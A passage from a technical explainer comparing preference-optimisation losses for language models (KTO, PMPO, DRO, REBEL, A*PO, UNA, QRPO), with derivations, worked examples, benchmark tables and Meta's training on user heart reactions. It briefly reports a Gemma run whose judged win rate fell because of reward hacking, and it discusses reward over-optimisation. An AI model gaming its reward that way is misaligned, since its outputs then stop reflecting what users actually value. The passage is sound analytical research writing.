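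"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" describes one case in which KTO has an advantage over DPO. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best DPO policy can still write B more often, whereas a KTO step with equal weights always makes A more likely relative to B. However, at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO only favours B if the reference model favours it by more than about 58 to 1. A KL penalty is meant to preserve some of such a strong prior preference, so DPO's behaviour here is not obviously a fault.

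### Learning from rejections alone

Sometimes only one kind of label exists. An app may have a report button and nothing else, or every attempt at a hard problem may fail. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, propose PMPO for such cases. It maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big).$$

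The divergence has its two distributions in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty, so it averages over the reference model's responses.

With $\alpha = 1$ and no penalty, this is ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, which is fairly safe because a log-probability cannot rise above zero. With $\alpha = 0$, training uses only rejected responses. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the penalty the policy could improve the objective forever by making one bad response less and less likely, and the objective would not specify what to write instead.

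The derivation shows how strong the penalty must be. The aim is to write what the reference model would write, given that the response is good. For rejections alone, this makes $\beta$ equal to 1 divided by the share of the reference model's responses that are bad. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, suppose that only the third response is bad. The share is 0.2, so $\beta = 5$, and the objective becomes, apart from a constant,

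$$-\log\pi_3 + 5\,\big(0.5\log\pi_1 + 0.3\log\pi_2 + 0.2\log\pi_3\big) = 2.5\log\pi_1 + 1.5\log\pi_2.$$

The terms in $\pi_3$ cancel. The best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0, which removes the bad one and keeps the ratio of the others. At $\beta = 10$ the bad response keeps a probability of 0.11. At $\beta = 2$ the coefficient of $\log\pi_3$ is −0.6, so the objective grows without limit as $\pi_3$ shrinks. The good responses would remain likely in this example, but in a neural network all responses share the same parameters, so continually pushing down the probability of one can ruin the rest.

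Experiments on simulated control tasks fit this account. Abdolmaleki and colleagues labelled half of each group of actions as bad, and for this split the derivation gives $\beta = 2$. Training on only the bad actions worked well only when $\beta$ was above 1, while $\beta$ made little difference when training on only the good actions.

Their strongest evidence that negative labels help comes from a robot that learns to stack objects from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor. Only the first 40,000 had labels. Imitating all the attempts earned an average reward of 24. Adding only the good labels raised it to 26, adding only the bad labels raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. They built the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gain is likely to be smaller in other projects.

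They also trained the language model Gemma 2B by sampling four responses to each prompt and labelling the two that a reward model scored highest as good and the other two as bad. The model learned faster from both kinds of label than from either alone, and the results were competitive with DPO. Partway through training, however, its win rate over the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, began to fall, which they attribute to reward hacking. The labels came from ranking responses to the same prompt, so they resemble comparisons more than user votes. PMPO works best when the developer computes the divergence exactly over every possible next token, because estimating it from samples takes many samples.

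### KTO against DPO

In the original KTO experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models, from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to a 30-billion-parameter Llama. They used three public datasets of comparisons, labelling each preferred response good and each rejected one bad. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with the target responses used in fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. Part of KTO's advantage on Llama arose because DPO without fine-tuning produced much longer responses full of invented conversation.

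In another experiment, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was trained on UltraFeedback, with one part of KTO changed at a time. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
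| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO, loss changed to $-\log\sigma$ | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO, loss changed to a straight line | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO, good examples weighted 2 | 43.0% | 45.3% |

KTO's gain over DPO in mathematics is large, but doubling one weight setting removes most of it. On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, KTO scored lower than DPO (31.2 versus 36.5).

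The one-response test was meant to show that KTO doesn't depend on pairs. It kept only one response to each prompt, which halved the data, and KTO still beat DPO. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, the same restriction removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate on the remaining data was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% on all the data and 60.0% for DPO, though these differences are within the margin of error. In a separate test of models trained on all the data, human judges preferred the KTO model's responses to the fine-tuning targets 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model. That difference was statistically significant, with 214 judgments for each model.

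Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with a simplified offline version of PPO, giving every good response a reward of +1 and every bad one −1. Even with these crude rewards, the method matched DPO on every model except the largest, although it was unstable and hard to tune.

Jung and colleagues got a less favourable result for KTO, which achieved only about half of DPO's gain in win rate on Anthropic-HH, one of the three datasets in the original mixture. Plain cross-entropy also trailed DPO, but adding the shift made it roughly as good as DPO, and better in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. When the labels came from thresholded scores instead of split pairs, KTO did not improve the 1.6-billion-parameter model on two of three datasets. Richemond and colleagues also report better results than KTO's, using regression on numeric scores.

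The two papers disagree most directly about cross-entropy. The $-\log\sigma$ row in the table is cross-entropy with KTO's reference point, and it loses 11 points on GSM8K. One likely reason is that KTO's estimate of the reference point $z$ cannot fall below zero, while BCO's can. If good responses have implicit rewards around −1 and bad ones around −3, BCO puts its reference point between them, at −2. With KTO's reference point, even the good responses fall below it, and cross-entropy gives them large gradients. Neither paper tested this explanation.

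Tuning may also account for some of the disagreement. Jung and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for every method, which is a fifth of the recommended starting value for KTO and twice the usual value for DPO. Tuning cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Ethayarajh and colleagues ran their main comparisons at DPO's usual rate and KTO still performed about as well as DPO.

All of this evidence dates from 2024 and comes from models of at most 30 billion parameters. Most of the labels were also unlike real votes. Splitting a comparison gives every prompt one good and one bad response, so the label doesn't depend on the prompt. That remains true when one of the two responses is kept at random, or when good responses are discarded at random. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried discarding good responses, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its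 DPO counterpart with 90% of them gone. These tests show that KTO can handle unpaired responses and unequal numbers of good and bad labels, but they don't cover the case where easy prompts get most of the praise and hard ones most of the complaints. KTO did badly when Jung and colleagues tested that case.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended KTO to new kinds of model and label. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model that refines a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. The probability of a response is hard to compute for such a model, so they used an estimate of a lower bound on it. They also replaced KTO's mismatched pairs with the average implicit reward of the batch, which needs no extra computation and can be negative. When half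 the examples in the batch are good, this average equals BCO's midpoint for that batch. The trained model beat the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on another, as scored by a judge model. Removing good examples hurt performance more than removing bad ones, which is consistent with the recommended weights.

In their code experiments, Nechnech and colleagues used pass-or-fail labels from tests, which were binary from the start. But they kept at most one passing and one failing program from the model for each problem, so here too the good and bad examples came from much the same prompts. DPO had little effect on their smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), raising its HumanEval score from 68.9% to 69.5% and leaving its BigCodeBench Hard score at 5.4%.

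A broader comparison found that no method was consistently best. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on judgments of one kind of text and tested them on another. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summarising news articles. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama's summaries to the reference summaries.

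| Fine-tuning before training on judgments | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 41.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| Reddit and news summaries | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| News summaries | 56.8% | 56.4% |

The better loss varies from row to row, and the fine-tuning data shifts the results by up to 30 points. The first row also contradicts the earlier finding that KTO works better than DPO without fine-tuning, at least when the model has to transfer to a new kind of text. Karouzos and colleagues also used a larger model to write news summaries, then labelled these good and the original summaries bad. DPO reached 78.5% and KTO 83.0%. Fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries, without good or bad labels, reached 83.4%.

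## Training by regression on numeric scores

KTO and BCO learn from good-or-bad labels. A developer who has numbers, such as test pass rates or ratings from 1 to 7, loses the difference between an adequate response and an excellent one by turning them into labels. Regression keeps that difference. The formula for the best policy can be rearranged into

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

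The right-hand side is the best policy's implicit reward, so a developer can train the policy to match the left-hand side:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2\right]$$

This loss gives each response's probability a target, and training moves the probability toward it from above or below. The equation holds for every response, so the data can come from people, another model or an old version of the policy. The only unknown is $Z(x)$, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

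### What happens without the constant

In the three-response example, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\beta\log Z$ is about 0.72. Subtracting 0.72 from each reward and dividing by $\beta$ gives the target for $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is +0.57 for the approved response and −1.43 for the other two. The policy that meets these targets is the best policy worked out earlier, which gives the approved response a probability of 0.88.

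Without $Z$, the targets are +2, 0 and 0. No policy can meet all three, so the trained policy only approximates them. The table shows the result when the three responses are as frequent in the data as in the reference model's output.

| Subtracted from every reward | Log-ratio targets | First response after training |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta\log Z$, or 0.72 | +0.57 and −1.43 | 0.88 |
| The average reward, or 0.50 | +1 and −1 | 0.83 |
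| Nothing | +2 and 0 | 0.73 |

Ignoring $Z$ has about the same effect here as doubling $\beta$. Subtracting the average reward recovers most of the loss, but the average is too small unless every response has the same reward, because $Z$ gives extra weight to high rewards.

The error is more serious when the data are incomplete. Suppose the only recorded response to this prompt is the second one, with a thumbs-down that the developer coded as 0. Without $Z$, the target leaves the response's probability unchanged, so the thumbs-down has no effect. If the developer had coded it as −1, it would make the response much less likely. Subtracting too much is also harmful, because it makes even good responses less likely and shifts their probability to text that nobody has judged.

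### Learning the constant: DRO

Richemond and colleagues train a second network, $V_\varphi(x)$, to predict $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the prompt. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), uses the squared loss above with $V_\varphi(x)$ in place of the unknown term and trains both networks together. For any fixed policy, the best value of $V$ is the average of reward minus implicit reward over the recorded responses to the prompt. In the example, this value starts at 0.50, the average reward, and rises to 0.72 as the policy improves.

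They prove that the best policy and the true $\beta\log Z(x)$ together minimise this loss, and that no other pair does if the recorded responses cover everything the reference model could write. Real data never come close to that coverage, which matters most when each prompt has only one response. If that response has a reward of 1, setting $V(x) = 1$ and leaving the policy unchanged gives a loss of zero for that prompt. The policy learns only if the value network can't memorise individual prompts and has to predict the score that similar prompts usually get. The policy then has to account for the difference between the actual score and that prediction. A large value network that sees the same data many times could therefore stop the policy from learning.

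$V$ resembles the baseline that PPO subtracts, but subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only when the responses come from the current policy. Richemond and colleagues point out that with recorded responses the contributions of $V$ no longer cancel, so removing it from the loss would bias the update.

They also bound the damage from a poor estimate. The error in any response's log-probability is at most

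$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_y\left|\,\Delta V(x)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right)\right|,$$

where $\Delta V$ is the error in the value function and $\mu$ is the distribution that the recorded responses came from. If $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta V = 0.05$ and the policy makes no response more than twice as likely as $\mu$ does, probabilities can be wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. The bound is zero when the policy and $\mu$ are the same, which agrees with the argument about baselines.

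Richemond and colleagues trained T5, an older Google model, on UltraFeedback, with the scores scaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the dataset. They used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, to judge which of two responses was better.

| Share of comparisons won | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
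| DRO against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

DRO clearly beat KTO at both model sizes, though by less with the larger model. DRO trained on the scores themselves, while KTO trained on labels that marked a response as good if its score was above its batch's average. The test therefore doesn't show how much of DRO's advantage came from its loss function and how much came from using the scores. Running DRO on the same labels would have separated the two effects. KTO also did best at $\beta = 5$, the highest of the three values tried, so a higher value might have narrowed the gap.

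DRO needs memory for a second network. Sharing one network between the policy and the value function reduced the win rate over the starting model from 76.6% to 55.5% in a shorter run.

### Cancelling the constant: REBEL

If a developer has scores for two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes $Z(x)$, as it does in DPO. REBEL, as Matrenok and colleagues present it, fits the difference that remains:

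$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big(\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is again the implicit reward. In the example, the first two responses differ by 1 in reward, so their log-ratios should differ by 2, which is the distance between +0.57 and −1.43.

DPO uses only which of two responses is better, while REBEL also uses the difference between their scores. For example, if the programs in one pair pass 90% and 80% of the tests, and those in another pass 100% and 0%, then at $\beta = 0.1$ REBEL aims for a difference in log-ratios of 1 for the first pair and 10 for the second. But REBEL, like DPO, constrains only the difference between the two log-ratios, not the value of each. It also needs two scored responses to each prompt, which rules out most user feedback.

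### Estimating the constant: A*PO

$Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses, so a developer can estimate it from a sample of those responses. The earlier figure of $10^{40}$ samples applies to rewards with no upper limit. When a program marks answers right or wrong, no reward exceeds 1, and $Z(x)$ is much easier to estimate.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this in a method called A\*PO. Before training, they sample eight answers to each mathematics problem from the reference model and compute

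$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\exp\big(r(x,y_i)/\beta\big)\right).$$

During training, the policy generates one answer to each problem, and the squared loss uses $\hat V(x)$ as the constant, so A\*PO doesn't need PPO's baseline network or GRPO's groups of answers.

The estimate depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Correct answers out of eight | Estimate at β = 0.5 | Estimate at β = 0.001 |
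|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

At $\beta = 0.001$, a single lucky answer moves the estimate from 0 to almost 1, so Brantley and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ for the estimate. They used $\beta = 0.001$ for training to let the policy move further from the reference model.

With two values of $\beta$, $\hat V$ no longer equals the constant in the formula. If one in eight answers to a problem is correct, the target log-ratio for a correct answer would be about 700. The reference model already gives correct answers about an eighth of the probability, so their combined log-ratio cannot exceed $\log 8$, or 2.1. The log-ratio therefore never gets near its target, and the loss behaves like reinforcement learning with a fixed baseline. This works because the answers come from the current policy, so an inaccurate constant does not bias the update.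 It would be risky with recorded data.

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 62.8% before training.

| Training method | MATH500 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 |
| A\*PO | 76.2% | 11.0 |

The lead over REBEL is eight problems, and with smaller models REBEL or GRPO was at least as accurate. The time saving is clearer, even counting the sampling before training. However, GRPO used only two answers per problem, and with so few, the rewards are often equal.

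The theory behind A\*PO requires the reference model to have some chance of solving every problem. If all eight of its answers to a problem are wrong, $\hat V$ is 0 and a typical new answer also gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns little from that problem until it happens to solve it. Brantley and colleagues suggest that such problems can be left out.

This method of estimating $Z$ does not suit human votes, because votes on the same response vary. Suppose that 60% of people would approve of each of the reference model's responses. The correct reward for every response is then 0.6, and so is the correct constant. But if the developer collects one vote on each response and puts the ones and zeros into the formula at $\beta = 0.1$, the estimate is about 0.95 for a large sample. Every response then seems worse than it should, and training makes all of them less likely. DRO's value function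 avoids this problem because squared error averages the votes before they are exponentiated.

### Assuming the constant away: UNA

*UNA* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) proposes one framework for votes, scores and comparisons. It trains the policy so that its implicit reward matches an explicit reward, and only the measure of mismatch varies with the type of feedback. For comparisons, the loss is the same as DPO's. For votes, the explicit reward is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. A function such as the sigmoid maps the implicit reward to between 0 and 1, and the loss is cross-entropy or squared error. For scores, the framework puts both rewards on a common scale and uses squared error.

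None of these losses contains $Z(x)$, because UNA assumes that it equals one. UNA proves that the best policy satisfies $r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) + \beta\log\lambda$ for a constant $\lambda$, then sets $\lambda = 1$. But the probabilities must add up to one, so $\lambda$ must equal $Z(x)$. The rewards determine its value, so a developer can't choose it. With rewards of 1 and 0, $Z(x)$ is above one whenever the reference model can write a response that earns a thumbs-up. In the three-response example, it is 4.19.

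The assumption is less harmful with the sigmoid. The vote loss becomes the cross-entropy with the reference point at zero, which Jung and colleagues used as the starting point for BCO. A thumbs-up still raises a response's probability and a thumbs-down lowers it, although BCO's experiments suggest that a shifted reference point works better.

Normalising scores across the whole dataset gives every prompt the same zero point. If that point is the middle of the scale, training makes every response to an easy prompt more likely when they all score 0.9. It also makes even the best response to a hard prompt less likely when all the responses score below 0.4. A developer could reduce this problem by subtracting an estimate of each prompt's usual score.

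Wang and colleagues trained four models on the ratings in HelpSteer2. To create votes, they labelled the better response to each prompt "good" and the other "bad". IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.2 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 |
| DPO | 26.3 | 19.6 | 28.3 | 40.2 |
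| KTO | 24.2 | 23.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| UNA on labels | 26.5 | 23.0 | 26.2 | 39.6 |
| UNA on scores | 37.3 | 35.1 | 29.8 | 53.5 |

UNA's apparently large advantage with scores comes from runs that used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, six times the rate for every other run. Most of the starting models had little or no training in following instructions, so a higher rate alone could raise these results by changing the models more. Wang and colleagues say they searched for the best settings for each method, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves the cause of the gain unclear. When the methods were trained on labels at equal learning rates, UNA beat KTO on all seven benchmarks with Mistral but lost on five of the seven with each of Llama and Qwen.

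UNA can also score the policy's new responses with a reward model during training. Training this way for 20,000 steps took 6.5 hours, compared with about 8 for PPO, and gave slightly better results on most benchmarks.

### Making the constant known: QRPO

The last approach changes the reward so that $Z(x)$ has a known value. $Z(x)$ depends only on how rewards are distributed among the reference model's responses, so a developer who knows this distribution can calculate it. The distribution is usually unknown, but replacing each reward with its quantile makes it known. Matrenok and colleagues call the resulting method quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO). It defines the new reward as the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

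$$r_q(x,y) = P_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big)$$

If there are no ties, 30% of the reference model's responses have a quantile below 0.3, 60% have one below 0.6, and so on. The new rewards are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original scores looked like, and the average of $\exp(r_q/\beta)$ is a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

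At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200 and $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so training makes a response more likely only if it scores above the 77th percentile of the reference model's responses.

| Quantile | Log-ratio target | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.70 | divided by 2,200 |
| 0.50 | −2.70 | divided by 15 |
| 0.77 | 0 | none |
| 0.90 | +1.30 | multiplied by 3.7 |
| 1.00 | +2.30 | multiplied by 10 |

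The best response's probability rises by a factor of about $1/\beta$, or about tenfold at $\beta = 0.1$. The pass mark also rises as $\beta$ falls, to the 95th percentile at 0.01 and the 99th at 0.001. Richemond and colleagues had noted that a single constant for all prompts gives the right policy only if the true $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every prompt. Quantile rewards meet this condition.

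The target policy behaves much like best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Using the logarithm of the quantile as the reward gives exactly the best-of-$N$ policy, with $N = 1/\beta + 1$, or 11 at $\beta = 0.1$. In preliminary experiments, the logarithm performed slightly worse than the plain quantile.

Developers have to estimate the quantile by sampling and scoring reference responses, and Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 for each prompt. With $n$ samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, where $q$ is the true quantile. At the 77th percentile, this is 0.13 for ten samples, and an error of that size changes a response's target probability by a factor of almost four when $\beta = 0.1$. These errors partly average out over many prompts, and they are far smaller than the error in estimating $Z$ directly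 from unbounded rewards.

Sampling reference responses also prevents users from supplying the scores directly. The same scorer has to judge the training response and the reference responses, and users never see the reference responses. To use QRPO with user votes, a developer must first train a reward model on those votes.

### What ranks lose, and what to do about ties

Quantiles keep the order of the scores but discard the distances between them, so a near tie can move the policy as far as a large difference. The same can happen when GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores. Quantiles also discard the level of the scores. Even if all of the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad, training raises the probability of the best one tenfold.

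Using quantiles also has the advantages that a prompt that gets high scores whatever the model writes no longer distorts the reward, and that the same $\beta$ has a similar meaning for different tasks and scorers. A quantile is still a comparison with the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues describe QRPO's signal as absolute, which is true only in the sense that training needs one response per prompt.

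Quantiles also can't distinguish between responses that score above everything the reference model writes, because they all get a quantile of 1. If the training data come from a stronger model, this may be true of most responses. A developer can partly restore the distances between scores by applying a function to the quantile. For example, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function turns uniformly distributed quantiles into normally distributed rewards, and $Z$ becomes $\exp\big(1/(2\beta^2)\big)$. However, this fixes the same reward distribution in advance for every prompt and doesn't recover the actual scores.

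The formula for $Z$ fails when scores tie, because the quantiles are no longer evenly spread. Suppose tests mark programs as pass or fail and the reference model fails a problem 90% of the time. Every failing program then has a quantile of 0.9, since 90% of programs score no higher. That is above 0.77, so training with the standard constant would make failing programs more likely.

For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating how often the reference model gets each one and calculating $Z$ from those shares:

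$$Z(x) = \sum_i P_{\text{ref}}(r_i|x)\,\exp\big(q_i/\beta\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the quantile of reward $r_i$. This puts the threshold in the right place, but quantiles are still a poor choice for pass-or-fail rewards. A passing program has a quantile of 1 and a failing one has a quantile of $1-p$, where $p$ is the reference model's pass rate, so the gap between them is only $p$. The table compares the best policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

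| Pass rate of the reference model | Best policy with quantile rewards | Best policy with rewards of 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 50% | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 99.9995% |

Quantile rewards give the weakest training signal on the hardest problems, where a strong signal is most needed. With rewards of 1 and 0, $Z(x)$ is $1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}$, so a developer who has already estimated $p$ can use the original rewards without transforming them.

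### How QRPO performed

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. SimPO is a variant of DPO that replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token, so that long responses don't gain from their length. The reward model ArmoRM supplied all the scores and labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

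| Training | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, and its lead over SimPO was at most 2.8 points. These results don't show that finer scores helped, because the estimated quantiles could take only a few values. On Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, QRPO used a single reference response per prompt. The estimated quantile was therefore 1 if the training response scored at least as high as that reference and 0 if it didn't, which is the result of a single comparison. On UltraFeedback, with three reference responses per prompt, the estimate could take four values.

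Code provides a better evaluation because the share of tests a program passes is naturally a number. The table shows how many tests, on average, the Llama model's programs passed on problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site.

| Training | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct programs | 18.8% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
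| QRPO | 32.7% |

Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the information that other methods lose when they convert pass rates to preferences. REBEL's result doesn't fit this explanation, since it was trained on the differences in pass rates and did worse than DPO, which was trained only on which program was better. QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, with reported error margins of 1.0 and 1.4. Matrenok and colleagues treated the pass rate as continuous, although a model that passes so few tests probably writes many programs that tie at zero.

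Matrenok and colleagues also tested each trained model for length bias by checking whether the implicit reward rose with a response's length relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. Among the Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, it rose with length for DPO and SimPO, even though SimPO's responses were shorter overall. The trend was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL. ArmoRM's training had included a correction for length, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the scores preserve this correction while preference labels lose it. REBEL's result supports this explanation, because REBEL trains on pairs as DPO does but uses the scores.

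A model can still give long answers when its implicit reward has less length bias. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model trained with QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before adjusting for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its responses had become much longer. The model trained with DPO won 34.3% before the adjustment and 39.4% after.

All the comparisons of DRO, A\*PO, UNA and QRPO described here come from the teams that proposed these methods. Matrenok and colleagues left out DRO, which had no public implementation, and KTO, so their experiments don't rank the methods that need only one response per prompt.

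### Where the probability goes offline

Setting an exact target for each recorded response was supposed to prevent the drift that DPO allows, in which good and bad responses both become less likely. Whether QRPO prevents it depends on $\beta$, which sets the quantile above which training aims to make a response more likely. In one preference dataset, the better responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is 0.77, and the better responses became more likely while the worse ones became less likely. At $\beta = 0.01$ the threshold is 0.95, and both became less likely.

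The formula requires this fall because the best policy at a small $\beta$ puts most of its probability on rare, excellent responses. But if the data contain no such responses, the loss gives the policy no information about what they look like. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at $\beta = 0.0003$, where training lowers the probability of nearly every response in the dataset and relies on the network to generalise towards better text. Performance improved quickly and later collapsed. They consider such settings unsuitable for a model that must do many tasks, since the damage may appear on tasks outside the training data.

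They recommend several rounds at a higher $\beta$, using the latest policy as the reference model and sampling new responses each time. If the reward stays fixed, $N$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same optimal policy as one round at $\beta/N$, because the exponents add. But quantiles change if the developer recalculates them against each new reference model. With the log-quantile reward at $\beta = 0.1$, one round gives best-of-11 sampling. A second round chooses the best of 11 responses that are each already the best of 11, which gives best-of-121, whereas a single round at $\beta = 0.05$ would give best-of-21. A developer who repeats QRPO should therefore expect the policy to move much further with each round than the formula for fixed rewards implies.

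The number of reference scores QRPO needs also depends on which model wrote the training responses. With responses from the reference model, results kept improving as reference scores were added, and at $\beta = 0.1$ these responses worked better than a stronger model's. One to three reference scores were enough for the stronger model's responses, probably because most of those responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference model wrote.

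The policy also drifts because the squared loss on recorded data is a weak substitute for the KL penalty. Expanding the square leaves a term in $\big(\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^2$, which discourages the policy from moving away from the reference policy. Richemond and colleagues note that this term has the same gradient as the KL divergence only when the responses come from the current policy. With old responses, the term restrains the policy only on those responses, so the policy can make unrecorded text much more likely without directly increasing the loss.

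Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, analyse the same weakness in DPO and a related squared loss for comparisons. In an example with four possible actions, they compared the directions in which the squared term and the true KL divergence pushed the policy. The directions matched when $\beta$ was large and the policy stayed near the reference model, but they diverged as $\beta$ shrank and could be opposed at very small values.

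Nguyen and colleagues address this by weighting each recorded pair by how likely it is under the current policy relative to the reference model. Responses that the policy is now unlikely to generate then have little effect on the loss. The weights are unstable for long responses because they are products of per-token ratios. If the policy makes each token of a 400-token response 1% more likely, the ratio for that response is already about 54. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, and they report less over-optimisation, especially at small $\beta$. Their method is designed for losses on pairs, and the weights can't correct for responses that are missing from the data.

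Sampling new responses during training supplies those missing responses. It also restores the link between the squared term and the KL divergence, which is an advantage of A\*PO and the online version of UNA. But something has to score each new response immediately. A test suite or a reward model can do that, while votes exist only for responses that an earlier model showed to users.

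## Adding user votes to a deployed model's training

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a response and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a model to earn more of these hearts and tested it on live users. The paper covers every step from choosing the signal to the live results, including a failure that the training caused.

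### Why Meta chose the heart

The team wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the last requirement, they checked which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They then used logistic regression to relate retention to the share of first-day responses that got each reaction, controlling for how much people had used the chatbot that day.

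| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying if its share rises by 10 percentage points |
|---|---|
| Love | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

All three results were statistically significant, but a rise of 10 percentage points is very large for a reaction that only 0.1% of responses receive. The most successful model in the live test raised that rate by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the regression implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

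Hearts probably don't cause people to stay, because someone who already likes the chatbot is more likely both to press the heart and to come back. Adjusting for the number of first-day prompts only partly corrects for this. The live test assigned users to models at random, so it could have settled the question, but the paper reports no retention result from it.

Retention is also weak evidence that a chatbot helps people. Some users may return every day out of loneliness or habit, and a user who got a complete answer to a tax question may have no reason to return that week.

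### What the reward model learned

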